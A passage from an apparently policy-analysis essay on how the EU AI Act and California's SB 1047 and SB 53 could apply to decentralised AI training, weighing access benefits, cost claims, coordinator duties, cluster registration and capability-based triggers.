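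The Act gives the Commission powers over providers, so the Commission would have trouble acting against a network that has no provider. Kryś and colleagues would judge decentralised AI by the risk it adds compared with what is already available. They think intervention may be unnecessary if decentralised AI stays well behind the frontier and defences improve in the meantime.

### Benefits of wider access

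Many people in this field see the loss of central control as an advantage. Gensyn, a start-up developing decentralised training, argues that the cost of frontier models has shut out all but the biggest companies. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* gives the company's mission as open-sourcing and distributing the best AI in the world. Both companies have a commercial interest in decentralised training, but others share the concern about concentrated power. Kryś and colleagues write that cheap, collectively owned models could protect individuals and countries from economic and political disempowerment.

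Decentralised training may also have an advantage in data. Owners of private conversations or car telemetry may be unwilling to give them to an AI company, but might allow training on their own machines, where the data stays under their control. Countries could cooperate on a model in the same way without sending data across borders. If this works, decentralised training might produce useful models that a centralised developer couldn't.

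Claims about cost are weaker. The Fair Observer opinion piece *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) describes decentralised networks as training "frontier-scale models" and says they have overcome every major objection, including cost. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of Grok 4's estimated compute, far below frontier scale. The piece also argues that home devices are already paid for and need no expensive cooling, but their owners still pay for electricity.

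*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of projects that combine blockchains and AI, finds that these projects usually don't report their total computing and communication costs. It also found no clear measurements of how costs change as models grow and their hardware spreads over more locations. Having volunteers bear the expenses may make a network cheaper for its organisers without making it cheaper overall.

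Access is also narrower than the word "open" suggests, since each participant in the Covenant-72B run needed at least eight B200 chips.

These benefits are a reason to keep the legal burden on small networks low, but they don't require an exemption for decentralised training. Every decentralised model published so far was trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. Above the threshold, the organisers would have to pay for evaluations, incident reporting and security, which might be difficult for a volunteer project. The security duty is particularly unsuited to a network like Covenant's, where all participants receive the weights that the provider is supposed to protect.

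### Possible remedies

#### Duties on coordinators

The most direct remedy would be for the Commission to state in its guidelines who counts as the provider of a network's model. It could name whoever sets the training configuration, selects the updates or publishes the final weights. Kryś and colleagues observe that most networks have either a central server that combines the updates or an organisation that assigns the work, so such a rule would cover most runs for now.

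If no such organisation exists, the authorities could turn to companies that provide essential services, such as storing the updates or hosting the finished weights. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have placed duties on companies that don't develop the model. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, it would have required operators of computing clusters to identify their customers and be able to shut down resources used to train an advanced model. The EU would probably need new legislation to place such duties on storage or cloud companies, because Chapter V applies to model providers.

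Duties on coordinators could also encourage networks to operate without one. Requiring a simple notification, with the planned number of parameters and training tokens and a contact person, would encourage this much less than making coordinators responsible for everything contributors do.

#### Registration of clusters

A register would help authorities find distributed runs by a single developer if it avoided the weaknesses of the US order. It would have to count together all the sites that a company owns or rents, and it couldn't make fast networking a condition for registration. Harned notes that SB 1047 had already dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre. Kryś and colleagues want to combine customer identification, workload monitoring and on-chip mechanisms, though they consider all this work preliminary.

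Registration does little to help identify truly decentralised runs. In the example with 290 participants, each would own only eight chips. A register of everyone who owns eight advanced chips would include many universities and ordinary businesses, but wouldn't show which of them were training a model together. The model's public log would be a better source for that.

#### Triggers based on capability

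A capability test doesn't depend on who owned the chips, how many replicas there were or how efficiently they trained, so it doesn't penalise a decentralised model for wasted compute. The AI Act already contains such a test, since the Commission can designate a model of any size based on benchmark results and other criteria.

The AI Office could test a large model being trained on an open network before training ended, which it usually can't do with a company's model. Lidin and colleagues published intermediate versions of Covenant-72B as well as the final one, and current weights are hard to keep secret when every participant receives them. The usual objection that capability is known only after training is therefore weaker for open networks.

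From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year and recommend any changes. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria, but it becomes harder to verify as the hardware spreads over more sites. Benchmark results are easier for outsiders to check, although a developer can't be sure of them in advance. A combined rule could keep the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold as the trigger for early notification and give benchmark results more weight in deciding which duties continue after release.
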